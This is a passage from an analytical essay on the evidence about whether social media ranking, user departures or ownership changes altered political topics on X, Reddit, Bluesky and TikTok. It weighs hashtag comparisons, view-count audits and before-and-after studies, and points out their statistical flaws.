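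*What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) misreads the scale of these results when it says that left-leaning users went from posting 45% more often than right-leaning ones to 5% less often. If we ignore people who voted for neither party, a 45-point lead means that Democrats wrote 72.5% of political posts and Republicans 27.5%, so Democrats wrote more than two and a half times as many. Democrats led partly because they had more users. Stray puts their earlier advantage among users at about 20 points, or 60% to 40%, in which case the average Democrat posted about 75% more than the average Republican.

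Stray's broader conclusion, that left-leaning users began to use X less rather than all leaving, fits the data. He suggests that many may have stopped visiting without deleting their accounts. Törnberg's figures suggest instead that Democrats still visited X in 2024 but posted about politics far less often, since survey respondents were asked whether they used the platform, not whether they had an account.

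Both surveys relied on people's memories, and Törnberg compared totals instead of tracking individuals. Prolific Democrats may have stopped posting, or they may have left while Democrats who post less stayed. The weighting is also crude, because it counts someone who posts several times a day as writing only ten times as many posts as someone in the lowest category above "never". The real gap is probably much larger, so the balance of posts could depend on a few people, and a survey of several thousand would include very few of them.

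The survey does not show whether politics gained or lost share on X. People of all kinds posted about it less often in 2024 than in 2020, but they may have posted less about everything else too. A change in who writes about politics could affect which political subjects come up, since the 2024 campaigns stressed different issues, but Törnberg did not measure that. Users who are politically alike also don't necessarily post mostly about politics. Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025), in *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, found that Bluesky's users were more alike politically than users of earlier platforms, yet only about 13% of posts were political. Some of the largest clusters of posts were about sexual content and game development.

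### How a few people can set the topics

Seckin and colleagues found that only about 15% of Bluesky accounts are active on a given day. Among those who do post, a few write a great deal. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* compared different ways of choosing accounts to study during midterm elections. Over 65% of the accounts chosen by sampling political tweets had posted more than a hundred such tweets, compared with 12% or less in the other groups, which included accounts linked to voters. The typical political tweet therefore comes from someone who tweets about politics far more than most users do.

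Suppose a platform has 1,000 users. Of these, 900 are occasional posters who each write one post a month, and a tenth of their posts are about politics. The other 100 each write 30 posts a month, and half of those posts are about politics. The table shows what happens when different people stop posting.

| Who stops posting | Posts left | Political posts left | Share about politics |
|---|---|---|---|
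| Nobody | 3,900 | 1,590 | 41% |
| 450 occasional posters | 3,450 | 1,545 | 45% |
| 50 frequent posters | 2,400 | 840 | 35% |

When 450 people leave, the share of politics changes by four points, and when 50 people go silent, it changes by six points in the opposite direction. Someone who looked only at membership would expect the larger group to have the larger effect.

Kitagawa's method uses weights based on viewing, so if the 50 frequent posters keep reading as much as before, it would count the whole fall in politics as a within-group effect.

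Ranking can also give frequent posters extra influence. Trending lists often depend on the number of posts, and ranked feeds on engagement, so a small group can push its subjects in front of people who never post about them. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, described a similar problem when he announced plans to phase out r/popular as a default feed in favour of personalised ones, saying that it mainly showed what the site's most active users liked, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). The change will make Reddit less useful for studying user turnover where ranking isn't personalised.

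Fulay and Roy (2023), in *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians*, measured hostility rather than topics, but their figures show how concentrated political posting is. Among the politically active users they sampled, the 10% who posted the most negative political content wrote 44% of it on Twitter and 52% on Reddit. Neutral political posts were a little less concentrated, at 38% and 43%. In Törnberg's surveys, people who felt most strongly for one party and against the other posted about politics most often.

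### Why people leave

A platform's own decisions can cause departures. Bisbee and Munger found that academics' tweeting changed most abruptly around 19 November 2022, when Musk reinstated Donald Trump's account. His purchase of Twitter had closed in late October. The timing suggests that academics were reacting to a moderation decision more than to the sale itself. Bisbee and Munger don't claim to have proved this, and activity had been falling slowly since 2021.

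Moderation can also drive conservatives off a platform. Twitter suspended Trump in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and removed many other accounts. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had answered a survey. By April 2022, 443 of them had become inactive, and these were more likely to belong to conservatives than the accounts that stayed active. Some owners may have left in protest, while Twitter may have suspended others.

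Banning a community doesn't necessarily end its influence. Fulay and Roy found that after Reddit banned r/The_Donald, hostile political comments from right-leaning users fell for a while, then rose again as other right-leaning subreddits contributed more of them. Members of the banned subreddit who stayed on Reddit could move to other communities.

Ranking could drive people away too, as Grajales believed it had on X, but there is less evidence for this. Platforms announce bans and reinstatements but often change their ranking without saying so, so researchers seldom have a date to compare with the departures. Even when they have one, other changes at the platform can make the timing hard to interpret. *X under Musk's leadership* notes that X lost most of its staff, including many who worked on safety, and disbanded an advisory council on moderation in the same period that its user base probably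 changed.

The clearest cases are those in which users moved for reasons unrelated to either platform's ranking. Brazil blocked X on 30 August 2024, and nearly half a million new accounts soon appeared on Bluesky, most of them using Portuguese. Brazil lifted the block on 8 October, and Seckin and colleagues think most of these users went back to X. A study of what Bluesky's users discussed before, during and after the block would come closer than the Reddit data to isolating the effect of turnover on topics.

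## Why do hashtag comparisons between platforms fail to settle the question?

The studies of Reddit and Twitter each followed one platform as its users changed. Other studies count the same hashtags on two platforms and attribute any unexplained difference to the algorithm. People add hashtags, such as #taylorswift, to their own posts as labels, so these counts measure what people post rather than what they are shown. The best-known dispute is over whether TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance then owned outright, promoted or hid political subjects to suit the Chinese government. Some of the evidence concerns topics, such as Tibet, and some concerns stance, mainly which side people took in the Israel-Hamas war.

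### Two hashtags, worldwide and in the United States

In the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Jeff Morris Jr, a former Tinder executive, argued in a widely read thread that Israel was losing the war on TikTok. As Gizmodo reported, he pointed out that videos tagged #standwithpalestine had 2.9 billion views, 14 times the 207 million for those tagged #standwithisrael.

The ratio of pro-Palestine to pro-Israel views on TikTok depended on the period and the place. Axios' *On TikTok, views of pro-Palestine posts far surpass views of pro-Israel posts* (2023) put it at nearly 4 to 1 worldwide over two weeks in late October. In the United States, #standwithisrael led #standwithpalestine by 46 million views to 29 million from 7 to 31 October, according to TikTok figures in Ynetnews' *TikTok denies pushing pro-Palestine content*.

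Much of the worldwide gap came from countries where support for the Palestinians is strong. Using data that TikTok published for advertisers, Semafor found that people in Malaysia had posted 39,000 videos tagged #istandwithpalestine in 30 days, while people in the United States had posted 10,000. The United States has about ten times Malaysia's population, so Malaysians posted these videos about 40 times as often per head. In Iraq, videos tagged with the Arabic word for Palestine had three billion views. Americans had also posted 7,000 videos tagged #istandwithisrael, which had almost the same number of views as their 10,000 tagged #istandwithpalestine.

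With differences this large, worldwide counts depend heavily on where a platform's users live. If people in some countries post about a subject 40 times as often as everybody else, a platform where they are 10% of users will have nearly three times as many posts about it per user as one where they are 2%. Counts are also affected when a country is missing from a platform. India has blocked TikTok since 2020, and according to another Semafor article, India's Hindu right had been posting large amounts of pro-Israel material on other platforms.

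### TikTok's defence

TikTok (2023) replied to its critics on 13 November. It attributed much of the gap to users in the Middle East and South East Asia, and argued that young Americans had leaned towards the Palestinians long before TikTok existed.

The polls TikTok cited give this second argument only modest support. In the Gallup figures, which VICE's *TikTok Says It’s Not the Algorithm, Teens Are Just Pro-Palestine* also quotes, 42% of American millennials sympathised more with the Palestinians and 40% more with the Israelis. In another poll TikTok cited, from late October 2023, its American users under 40 were slightly more likely to support Israel (33%) than Palestine (28%). An audience split so evenly would not post far more for one side unless that side's supporters were much keener to post. That is possible, since a small minority writes most political posts on other platforms, but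 the polls didn't measure how keen each side's supporters were to post.

TikTok also compared itself with its American rivals. Instagram had 5.7 million posts tagged #FreePalestine and 214,000 tagged #standwithIsrael, a ratio of 27 to 1. On Facebook the ratio was 40 to 1. Drew Harwell, a Washington Post reporter, found this persuasive. He said in WNYC Studios' *News and Views of War Through the Lens of TikTok* that one sign of manipulation would be a dramatically different pattern on TikTok than elsewhere, but that American networks showed basically the same gap.

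The comparison makes it less likely that TikTok alone created the gap. But the two hashtags are a poor match, because #FreePalestine is an established slogan, while nine in ten American videos tagged #standwithIsrael were less than a month old. Instagram and Facebook also rank their feeds, so comparing TikTok with them can't show what people would post without ranking. TikTok itself called blunt comparisons of hashtags "severely flawed" in a statement that also included some.

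### The Network Contagion Research Institute's ratios

A month later, the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online threats, applied TikTok's method to other subjects. For *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), it looked up the number of posts under each hashtag on Instagram and TikTok between 8 and 12 December and divided Instagram's count by TikTok's. Instagram had about 2 billion users and TikTok about 1.5 billion, and the institute expected ratios of roughly 1.5 to 2.

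The table shows the results by subject. The figures for pop culture and American politics come from Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics*.

| Hashtags about | Instagram posts for each TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | 2.2 |
| American politics | 2.6 |
| Support for the Palestinians | 1.3 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Support for Ukraine and the war there | 8.5 |
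| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Support for Kashmir | less than 0.01 |

The institute argued that hashtag ratios for ordinary subjects were close to the ratio of users between the platforms, while those for subjects sensitive to the Chinese government were far from it. It described the ratios for sensitive subjects as above 10 to 1, although those for Israel and Ukraine were lower. It concluded that there was "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to China's interests.

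### What else differs between Instagram and TikTok

Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the hashtag counts covered each platform's whole history. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had seven more years to collect posts about Tibet. American Google searches for Tibet rose sharply in December 2016, when Instagram existed but TikTok's international version did not. They also rose sharply in April 2008, but that rise can't have added to Instagram's count because neither platform existed yet.

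For the difference in age to explain the higher ratios, most of Instagram's posts on these topics would have to predate TikTok. If people had posted about Tibet at the pop-culture ratio since TikTok's launch, 2.2 of every 37.7 Instagram posts about it would date from that period, and the other 94% would have to be older. By the same rough calculation, 80% of Instagram's posts about the Uyghurs and 74% of those about Ukraine would have to predate TikTok. The Ukraine figure is hard to believe because the full-scale invasion began in 2022. Matzko identified a real error, but it probably doesn't explain all of the higher ratios.

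His other main objection was that the platforms' users differ in age. The largest group of American TikTok users was aged 10 to 19, while the largest group on Instagram was aged 25 to 34. Someone who was at university during the Tibetan uprising of 2008 is more likely to post about Tibet than someone who was a baby at the time. The same could be true of Ukraine, but nobody in the dispute measured how often each age group posts about either subject.

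The results also depend on which hashtags the analysts chose. Three of the four for Taiwan were #taiwan, #taiwanlife and #amazingtaiwan, which suit holiday photos at least as well as politics. People may prefer Instagram for holiday photos. For Kashmir, the institute counted only three hashtags, all built on the phrase "stand with Kashmir". Reason found 8.8 million Instagram posts under plain #kashmir, compared with 370,000 under the three the institute used.

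Ordinary hashtags can serve as a placebo test, because nobody suspects TikTok of hiding them for China. Reason listed several ratios from the institute's own data. Instagram had 19.4 posts tagged #potus (President of the United States) for every one on TikTok, while the ratio was 6.8 for #prolife and only 0.6 for #trump2024. If a high ratio were enough to show suppression, the #potus figure would suggest that TikTok was suppressing the American presidency more severely than the Uyghurs. The averages for ordinary subjects look stable partly because they combine hashtags that vary widely.

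The strangest result is for Kashmir. TikTok showed 229 million posts under the three hashtags, which the institute thought unlikely to have happened without TikTok's knowledge and consent. Reason magazine suggested that somebody might have used bots to flood the platform. The count could also be wrong, and even if it is right, we can't tell from it whether anybody saw the posts.

A ratio also can't show which platform is unusual. Instagram operates in India, whose government opposes Kashmiri independence, so Instagram may have had more reason than TikTok to limit posts about it. A high ratio for Tibet could mean that TikTok hid the subject, that Instagram promoted it, or that neither platform intervened.

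Adding more hashtags wouldn't solve this, because the analysts would still be comparing two platforms that differ in age, countries, users, format and ranking. Matzko proposed counting only posts from a period when both platforms existed, which would deal with platform age. Splitting the counts by country and age group, as Kitagawa's method would, could account for more of the differences. Any remaining gap might still come from something other than ranking, such as moderation. The institute's report mentions a 2019 Guardian story that TikTok had told moderators to censor videos about Tiananmen Square. Deleting posts lowers the hashtag count even if the ranking treats all subjects alike.

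### Replies to the critics

Reason asked the institute about the launch dates but had received no reply when it published its article. In a Canadian parliamentary hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, a speaker defended the study against the claim that it had been debunked by saying that its method was TikTok's own. This is a fair criticism of TikTok, but it doesn't make the method reliable for either side.

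Soon after the report appeared, TikTok removed the hashtag search that the report had relied on, according to Engadget's *TikTok pulled a hashtag-tracking feature researchers used to study the platform*. In January 2024 the company also stopped displaying each hashtag's view count. Harwell (2024) reports in *TikTok removes feature that critics used to study Israel-Gaza war videos* that TikTok said people had misused the search tool, while Joel Finkelstein of the institute accused the company of eliminating transparency.

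*Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users’ beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a scientific reply. The team, which included members of the institute, called the hashtag study preliminary and tried a better design. In July 2024 they opened 24 new accounts on each of three platforms, all posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. Each account searched for one term, and the team classified up to 300 videos per term. The table shows the percentage of videos that criticised the Chinese government.

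| Search term | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 19.6% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Tibet | 5.0% | 31.7% | 12.0% |
| Uyghur | 10.7% | 84.0% | 19.0% |
| Xinjiang | 2.3% | 17.3% | 21.7% |

This is stronger evidence than the hashtag ratios, because it records what similar new users would find. But the available content still differed between platforms. A TikTok search for "Tiananmen" stopped after 158 videos, which could mean that TikTok was hiding or deleting others, or that its users had posted few.

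Finkelstein and colleagues rejected the possibility that TikTok's users simply prefer material favourable to China. Their searches returned three times as many favourable videos as critical ones, even though the critical videos averaged about 114,000 likes and the favourable ones 28,000. But likes per video don't show how many videos exist. If people had posted 250 favourable videos and 84 critical ones, an unbiased search could return all of them, however popular the critical ones were. The study makes suppression more plausible, but it can't distinguish the effects of ranking from those of deletion or a lack of posts. It also tested search results, which may differ from the For You feed.

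### Posts and views per post

Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had data that could separate how much people posted from how widely TikTok showed their posts. *Getting to know the TikTok Research API* describes her use of a TikTok service that gives approved researchers each video's view count. She collected American posts with hashtags about the war from 12 three-day periods between October 2023 and January 2024. She used the hashtags to classify posts by side, and a check of 50 posts from each side found the labels more than 90% accurate.

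| Posts | Number | Total views | Views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Palestinian | 170,430 | 236 million | 1,386 |
| Pro-Israel | 8,843 | 14 million | 1,584 |
| General, mostly news | 101,706 | 492 million | 4,833 |

The gap in total views is the product of two ratios:

ratio of views = ratio of posts × ratio of views per post

Pro-Palestinian posts outnumbered pro-Israel ones by 19.3 to 1 but averaged 12.5% fewer views each, so they had 16.9 times as many views in total. The gap in total views therefore came entirely from the number of posts. General posts averaged many more views than either side's.

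Edelson said in Northeastern University's *Pro-Palestinian posts significantly outnumbered pro-Israeli posts on TikTok, new Northeastern research shows* that TikTok had amplified each side more at different times, but both equally over the whole period. Pro-Israel posts averaged 336 views in the period beginning on 17 October and 2,555 in the one beginning on 27 October, for reasons she couldn't identify.

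"Amplified" here means views per post, which is not the same as the effect of ranking. Suppose 1,000 people watch only pro-Palestinian videos and 1,000 watch only pro-Israel ones, and each person watches ten. If there are 950 pro-Palestinian videos and 50 pro-Israel ones, the pro-Palestinian videos will average about 11 views and the pro-Israel ones 200. So when demand is equal, the side with far fewer posts should get far more views per post. TikTok's nearly equal averages suggest either that demand was almost as lopsided as posting, or that ranking spread views across posts without matching them closely to each side's demand, and Edelson's data can't show which.

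The choice of hashtags may also have widened the gap in posts. The pro-Palestinian list included #ceasefire, #airstrike and #warcrimes, which are broader than most of the tags on the pro-Israel list. The service often reported fewer views than the app did, even for videos that were months old. The shortfall would not affect the ratio if it was similar on both sides, but nobody has shown that it was.

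### When the average and the median disagree

Radway and Edelson (2025), in *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On*, repeated the analysis for 2 to 10 September 2025 with revised hashtags. They found about 17 pro-Palestinian posts for every pro-Israel one. The average pro-Palestinian video had 11,500 views, compared with 2,400 for the average pro-Israel video. But a few very popular videos had raised the pro-Palestinian average. The median pro-Palestinian video had only 472 views, fewer than the 565 for the median pro-Israel video.

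Edelson compares going viral to a lottery in Northeastern University's *Pro-Palestinian posts on TikTok continue to vastly outnumber pro-Israel posts, research shows* (2025). The pro-Palestinian side had 17 times as many posts, so it was more likely to have one go viral. Having more posts doesn't raise the expected views per post, but it makes the side's average more likely to include a viral hit. Suppose one video in 10,000 gets 20 million views and the others get 500 each. A set of 17,000 videos will probably include at least one hit, which is enough to raise its average to almost 1,700 views. A set of 1,000 will contain no hit nine times out of ten, leaving its average at 500. The larger side therefore appears to have an advantage per video, even though every video had the same chance of going viral.

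Luck may not be the whole explanation. Edelson also describes TikTok as "inherently majoritarian", because it favors videos that will appeal to very large numbers of people. A minority view has fewer potential viewers, so it is less likely to go viral. In that case, the ranking and the audience would both contribute to the gap, because the ranking would exaggerate a difference in what people want. Audience opinion had also changed by then. Radway and Edelson cite a Pew poll from April 2025 in which 71% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans under 50 had a negative view of Israel, both much higher than in 2022.

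The two hashtag groups covered somewhat different topics. Only eight of the 20 most-viewed pro-Israel videos expressed support for Israel, directly or indirectly. Many were about antisemitism, and the pro-Israel hashtags included #antisemitism and #jewishpride. Some of the difference in views may therefore come from the videos' subjects rather than the side they took.

The news outlet JNS (2025) nevertheless presented the study as showing how far TikTok "amplified pro-Hamas content", and gave the 17-to-1 ratio as its first piece of evidence. That ratio measures what people posted, so it would be the same even if TikTok had shown none of the pro-Palestinian videos to anyone.

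### Half a million observations of 67 accounts

Counting views for individual accounts avoids some of these problems but introduces another. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether TikTok was giving one side of a political dispute less reach. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of disputes over immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. Every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded the public view counts of the accounts' recent videos, collecting 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos.

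Reach here means views per thousand followers. In the pooled hourly observations on Israel and Palestine, pro-Israel videos had greater reach, with a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. That is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two sides had equal reach. Taken at face value, the result would be overwhelming evidence that TikTok was suppressing pro-Palestinian videos, the opposite of what its American critics had alleged.

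When the researchers gave each account a single value, the gap disappeared for Israel and Palestine (p = 0.81) and for Trump (p = 0.71). There were too few videos about immigration enforcement to draw a conclusion.

The pooled calculation treated every hourly reading as new evidence, but a video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as at two. It was like weighing 25 people thousands of times each and claiming to have weighed a crowd. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

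design effect = 1 + (readings per video − 1) × correlation between readings

The videos on the three subjects had about 184 readings each, and readings of the same video had a correlation of 0.98, which gives a design effect of about 180. The 173,050 readings therefore contained about as much information as 960 independent ones. Even 960 is too high, because videos from the same account share its followers, style and language. The comparison for Israel and Palestine used only 25 accounts.

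Ibrahim and Girmay showed the error by randomly reassigning the accounts to sides 3,000 times, so that any gap was due to chance. A sound test should give a significant result in about 5% of such reassignments. The account-level test did so in 4% of them and the pooled test in 95%.

*The Image War Moves to TikTok* (Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai, 2025) compared 318 videos from two hashtags during the fighting of May 2021. According to Ibrahim and Girmay, the tests in this earlier study treated each video as independent even when several came from one account. The Network Contagion Research Institute's hashtag totals don't separate posts by account, so they don't show whether a million posts came from a million people or from a few thousand very busy accounts.

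### Account size and language

Choosing the right unit doesn't make the two sides comparable. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, even though Ibrahim and Girmay had tried to cover similar ranges of size. On TikTok, most views come from people who don't follow the account, and for videos on this subject, view counts hardly depended on follower counts. If one account has 3.6 times as many followers as another, dividing views by followers makes it look suppressed, with 72% fewer views per follower, even when their videos have the same number of views.

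Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, which pro-Israel accounts hardly ever did. Arabic and English videos have different potential audiences, so a gap in reach could come from where viewers live and which languages they understand. Among English videos alone, the account-level gap was still not significant, and it slightly favoured the pro-Palestinian side. The researchers also first recorded the typical pro-Israel video 128 hours after publication and the typical pro-Palestinian one within an hour, when it had had little time to collect views. Comparing only videos first recorded within a day of publication didn't produce a significant gap either.

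### What the null result leaves open

Ibrahim and Girmay found no significant gap in reach between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian accounts, and they report no evidence of "moderate-to-large" suppression. But their estimate, based on 25 accounts, is too imprecise to rule out a large gap. They measure the gap as the chance that a randomly chosen pro-Israel account has more reach than a randomly chosen pro-Palestinian one, minus the chance of the reverse. The estimate was 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.51. That interval runs from the pro-Palestinian account having more reach in seven out of ten pairings to the pro-Israel account having more in three out of four.

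The design would also miss some kinds of interference. TikTok could demote a few posts by each account, such as those using a particular phrase, without changing the account's median much. It could also penalize pro-Palestinian videos and still leave the two sides with equal reach. Those videos received more likes, shares and saves per view, so they should have spread further if TikTok rewards those reactions, but a penalty could have cancelled that advantage. Ibrahim and Girmay think a more engaged audience is the more likely explanation, but they accept that engagement doesn't rule out suppression.

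The accounts were hand-picked, and the data date from after TikTok's American business changed owners, so they can't show how TikTok treated either side in 2023. The comparison is also between stances on the same subject. If TikTok had halved the reach of every video about Israel and Palestine, whichever side it took, the comparison would not have revealed it.

### Posting can follow reach

Edelson found that the gap lay in posting, which seems to favour the audience explanation. But ranking can also influence what people post, because creators notice which subjects get a response.

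Similarly, one creator in BBC's *Slick videos or more 'authentic' content?* said her views fell when she began posting about Palestine after 7 October, then climbed over the following weeks as she posted more about it and new viewers discovered her. Her reach and posting rose together, so her account doesn't show which drove the other. Edelson's data give a hint about the order, since views per post fell steeply on all sides from 15 December 2023 and posting declined only afterwards. Edelson thought the two declines might be related but said it would take more data to know. Creators may have been reacting to smaller audiences, or viewers may have lost interest before creators did.

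If creators post more about subjects that get more views, equal views per post can conceal an earlier effect of ranking. Suppose two subjects have 100 videos each on TikTok. For a month, TikTok gives one subject three times as many views per video as the other, and creators respond by making 1,000 more videos about it. TikTok then goes back to treating both alike. A researcher who collects data the next month finds 11 times as many videos on one subject but equal views per video, and attributes the whole gap to what people chose to post. To detect the earlier effect, the researcher would have to follow the same creators from before the boost and compare them with similar creators whose videos TikTok had not boosted.

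## What do changes of owner or ranking policy reveal?

When a platform changes owner or announces a new ranking policy, outsiders can compare the platform's topics before and after the change. This comparison covers everyone on the platform, unlike an experiment on a few thousand people, so it can pick up slow effects such as creators changing their subjects. But it can't separate the effects of the new owner or policy from those of anything else that happened around the same time.

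Researchers therefore look for a comparison group that shows what would have happened anyway, such as another platform, people who don't use the platform, or a topic the change shouldn't affect. The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, is

effect = change on the platform − change in the comparison group

Suppose politics rises from 10% to 16% of posts on a platform after a change of owner, and from 8% to 12% on a rival platform in the same weeks. If politics would otherwise have risen by the same number of points on both platforms, the new owner's effect is 6 − 4, or two percentage points. If it would have risen by the same proportion, it would have reached 15% anyway, and the effect is only one point. Researchers can check whether the two platforms moved together before the change, but even if they did, they might have responded differently to the next big story even without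 the new owner.

### How much the news can change by itself

News is often the most serious rival explanation. King, Schneer and White (2017) measured its effect directly in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets and had groups of them publish stories on a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. For each set of stories, they chose two similar weeks and randomly picked one for publication. Twitter's ranking and user base were therefore the same, on average, in weeks with and without the stories.

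Over a week, the stories added 13,166 Twitter posts about the policy area. That is 62.7% of a normal day's volume of about 21,000 posts, and about 9% of a normal week's. The effect is large for a few stories in small outlets, and an election or a shooting that every outlet covers could easily have a much larger one. The experiment measured what people posted, not what they saw, and Twitter's systems may have helped the stories spread. Still, it shows that discussion of a topic can grow noticeably within days without a change in the ranking policy or the user base.

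### TikTok's new owners

On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced a deal that gave investors led by the software company Oracle control of its American business. Within days, users complained that they couldn't post criticism of President Trump or of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), that such videos got no views, and that politics had largely vanished from their For You feeds. Some shared side-by-side view counts for CNN's and the Democratic Party's accounts, according to The Deep Dive. Many suspected that Oracle's Larry Ellison, an ally of Trump, was responsible.

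Eight researchers tested these claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* They tracked public posts containing "ice", "trump", "epstein" and the names of Renee Good and Alex Pretti, who had been shot dead in Minneapolis that month. For comparison, they tracked "recipe" and "oscar". The number of posts with any of these keywords fell to almost zero on 25 January, three days after the takeover. Mentions of ICE and the two victims recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of political and non-political videos also collapsed together and then began to rebound.

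TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre. That fits the timing of a winter storm that was causing power cuts in the region where Oracle has three data centres. The recipes are stronger evidence, since an owner who wanted to protect Trump would have no reason to hide them. The comparison makes a sudden, large suppression of political videos very unlikely.

It can't rule out a smaller or more selective change. Suppose videos about ICE normally get 100 million views a day, 70 million for critical videos and 30 million for supportive ones. If TikTok halved the reach of the critical videos and supportive ones filled the gap, the total would still be 100 million. Public view counts also combine viewers around the world, so a change confined to American feeds would look smaller than it was. And they don't show what share of any one person's feed was political, which is what many users were complaining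 about.

Comparing videos about ICE with recipe videos accounts for a power cut, which affects every subject, but not for news such as a shooting, which affects interest in ICE and not in cooking. If Pretti's death would otherwise have doubled the views of videos about ICE, but TikTok had halved their reach, their views would have stayed level, just like those of recipe videos.

The takeover date may also be the wrong one to study. TikTok told NPR that it had not changed its algorithm since the new investors arrived, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight researchers, replied that outsiders can't verify this. ByteDance still owns the algorithm, and the plan is to retrain it on Americans' data. Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok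 saga*. Retraining could alter topics gradually, months after the takeover, without any announcement. It would also make the effects of the algorithm and the user base harder to separate, since a model trained only on Americans' data may recommend different topics because its audience is different, even if its design is the same.

In a later check, Ibrahim and Girmay collected hourly view counts in April 2026 and found no significant gap in reach between accounts for and against Trump. When they compared individual videos, adjusting for follower count and video age, the estimate leaned towards the pro-Trump side but was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.22). Their data don't cover the period before the takeover or compare politics with other subjects, so they can't show whether TikTok reduced the reach of political videos as a whole.

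### News links on Twitter after the sale

The record since Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 is longer, but two studies of news links appear to disagree about what happened after the sale.

Deen Freelon and colleagues were already recording the news links in about 900 users' timelines when Musk bought Twitter. Stray reports that the average slant was a little left of centre before the sale and had not changed six months later. *Unveiling X/Twitter*, from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, reports that the share of political content and the accuracy ratings of the sources were also stable. The political share is the study's closest measure of topics. Furl's *What's in your PIE?* notes that more than 10% of links were politically relevant.

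Stray presents the results as what users saw, but the software rebuilt a chronological timeline for each person from the accounts they followed, rather than recording the ranked feed. Musk could have replaced the ranking entirely, and the measurement would have changed only if users then followed different accounts or those accounts began to share different links. The study is therefore evidence that the supply of news from followed accounts stayed stable, but it is not direct evidence about ranking.

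*Declining information quality under new platform governance* (Özturan, Quintana-Mathé and colleagues, 2025) found a change in the links people shared between January 2022 and April 2023, using a 10% sample of all tweets and a fixed panel of 1.6 million American voters. The researchers counted a news site as low quality if the company NewsGuard rated its reliability below 60 out of 100. Such sites supplied about 10% of news links. The last column of the table applies the measured changes to a starting share of exactly 10%.

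| Sample | Links to higher-quality sites | Links to low-quality sites | Low-quality share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | down 16.6% | down 0.3% | 11.7% |
| American voters | down 27.8% | down 23.0% | 10.6% |

Low-quality sites gained share because links to better sites fell faster, not because people shared more links to low-quality ones. This is much what we would expect if users had left, and Özturan and colleagues list departures among the possible causes, along with ranking, looser moderation and news organisations posting less. Newcomers can't explain the change in the voter panel, since none could join it, but members who went quiet could. The researchers did not separate those members from the ones who kept posting but changed what they shared.

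The study had no comparison group. It used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and treats the projection as what would have happened without the sale. In the voter panel, the average reliability score had been rising by 0.34 points a month. It dropped by 1.45 points at the sale and then fell by 0.37 points a month. Five months after the sale, the score was about 5.0 points below the projection. The assumption that the earlier improvement would have continued accounts for 1.7 points of that gap.

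That assumption rests on ten months of data, too few to show how the score usually changes in winter or around an election. The midterm elections took place twelve days after the sale. The researchers moved the assumed date of the sale by up to three months in either direction and found a significant effect only at the real date or later. This makes it less likely that a gradual decline had begun before Musk arrived, but the test can't separate the effect of the sale from that of the election.

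The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Freelon's team measured what 900 people received from accounts they followed, while Özturan and colleagues measured what people across the platform chose to share. A drop of a few points on a 100-point scale could also go unnoticed in a sample of 900, particularly with a different set of ratings. Only about one in 200 tweets in the larger study linked to a rated news site, so neither result shows whether Twitter as a whole became more or less political.

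Some subjects may have received less attention. Columbia Business School reports that engagement with fact-checkers' accounts fell by 52% from the first quarter of 2022 to the same quarter of 2023, and that engagement with pro-science accounts also fell. Comparing the same months avoids seasonal differences, but the fall could have come from changes to the ranking, from fact-checkers posting less, or from their readers leaving.

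### What else changed at Twitter

The sale was followed by so many other changes that it can't serve as a test of any one of them.

| Date | What happened | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Musk bought Twitter and fired its top executives | Ownership |
| November 2022 | Twitter cut half its staff and reinstated Donald Trump and several far-right figures | Moderation, users |
| November 2022 | The United States held midterm elections | News |
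| From late 2022 | Many academics and environmentalists posted less | Users |
| December 2022 | Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council | Moderation |
| February 2023 | Twitter adjusted its ranking | Ranking |
| During 2023 | Twitter showed more posts from accounts users didn't follow, and shared revenue with more creators | Ranking, posting |
| April 2023 | Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data | Measurement |

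The last row shows why so many studies stop after six months. The ranking changes that seem most likely to have affected topics mostly came near the end of that period or later.

### Comparing users with non-users

Serlin and Yorgason (2026), in *Buying Followers*, used surveys to work around the lack of platform data. They took 145 questions about political issues that the Pew Research Center had asked the same Americans before and after the sale of Twitter. Among the 8,362 respondents, they compared people who had used Twitter daily in May 2021 with everyone else.

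After the sale, daily Twitter users' answers became more conservative relative to the others' by about 0.04 standard deviations, roughly a third of the gap between men and women. The two groups had not been moving apart in that direction before the sale. The shift remained when the researchers compared people of the same age, sex, race, education and party. Heavy users of other social networks who weren't on Twitter daily showed little or no such shift, which makes it less likely that some event moved everyone who spends a lot of time online.

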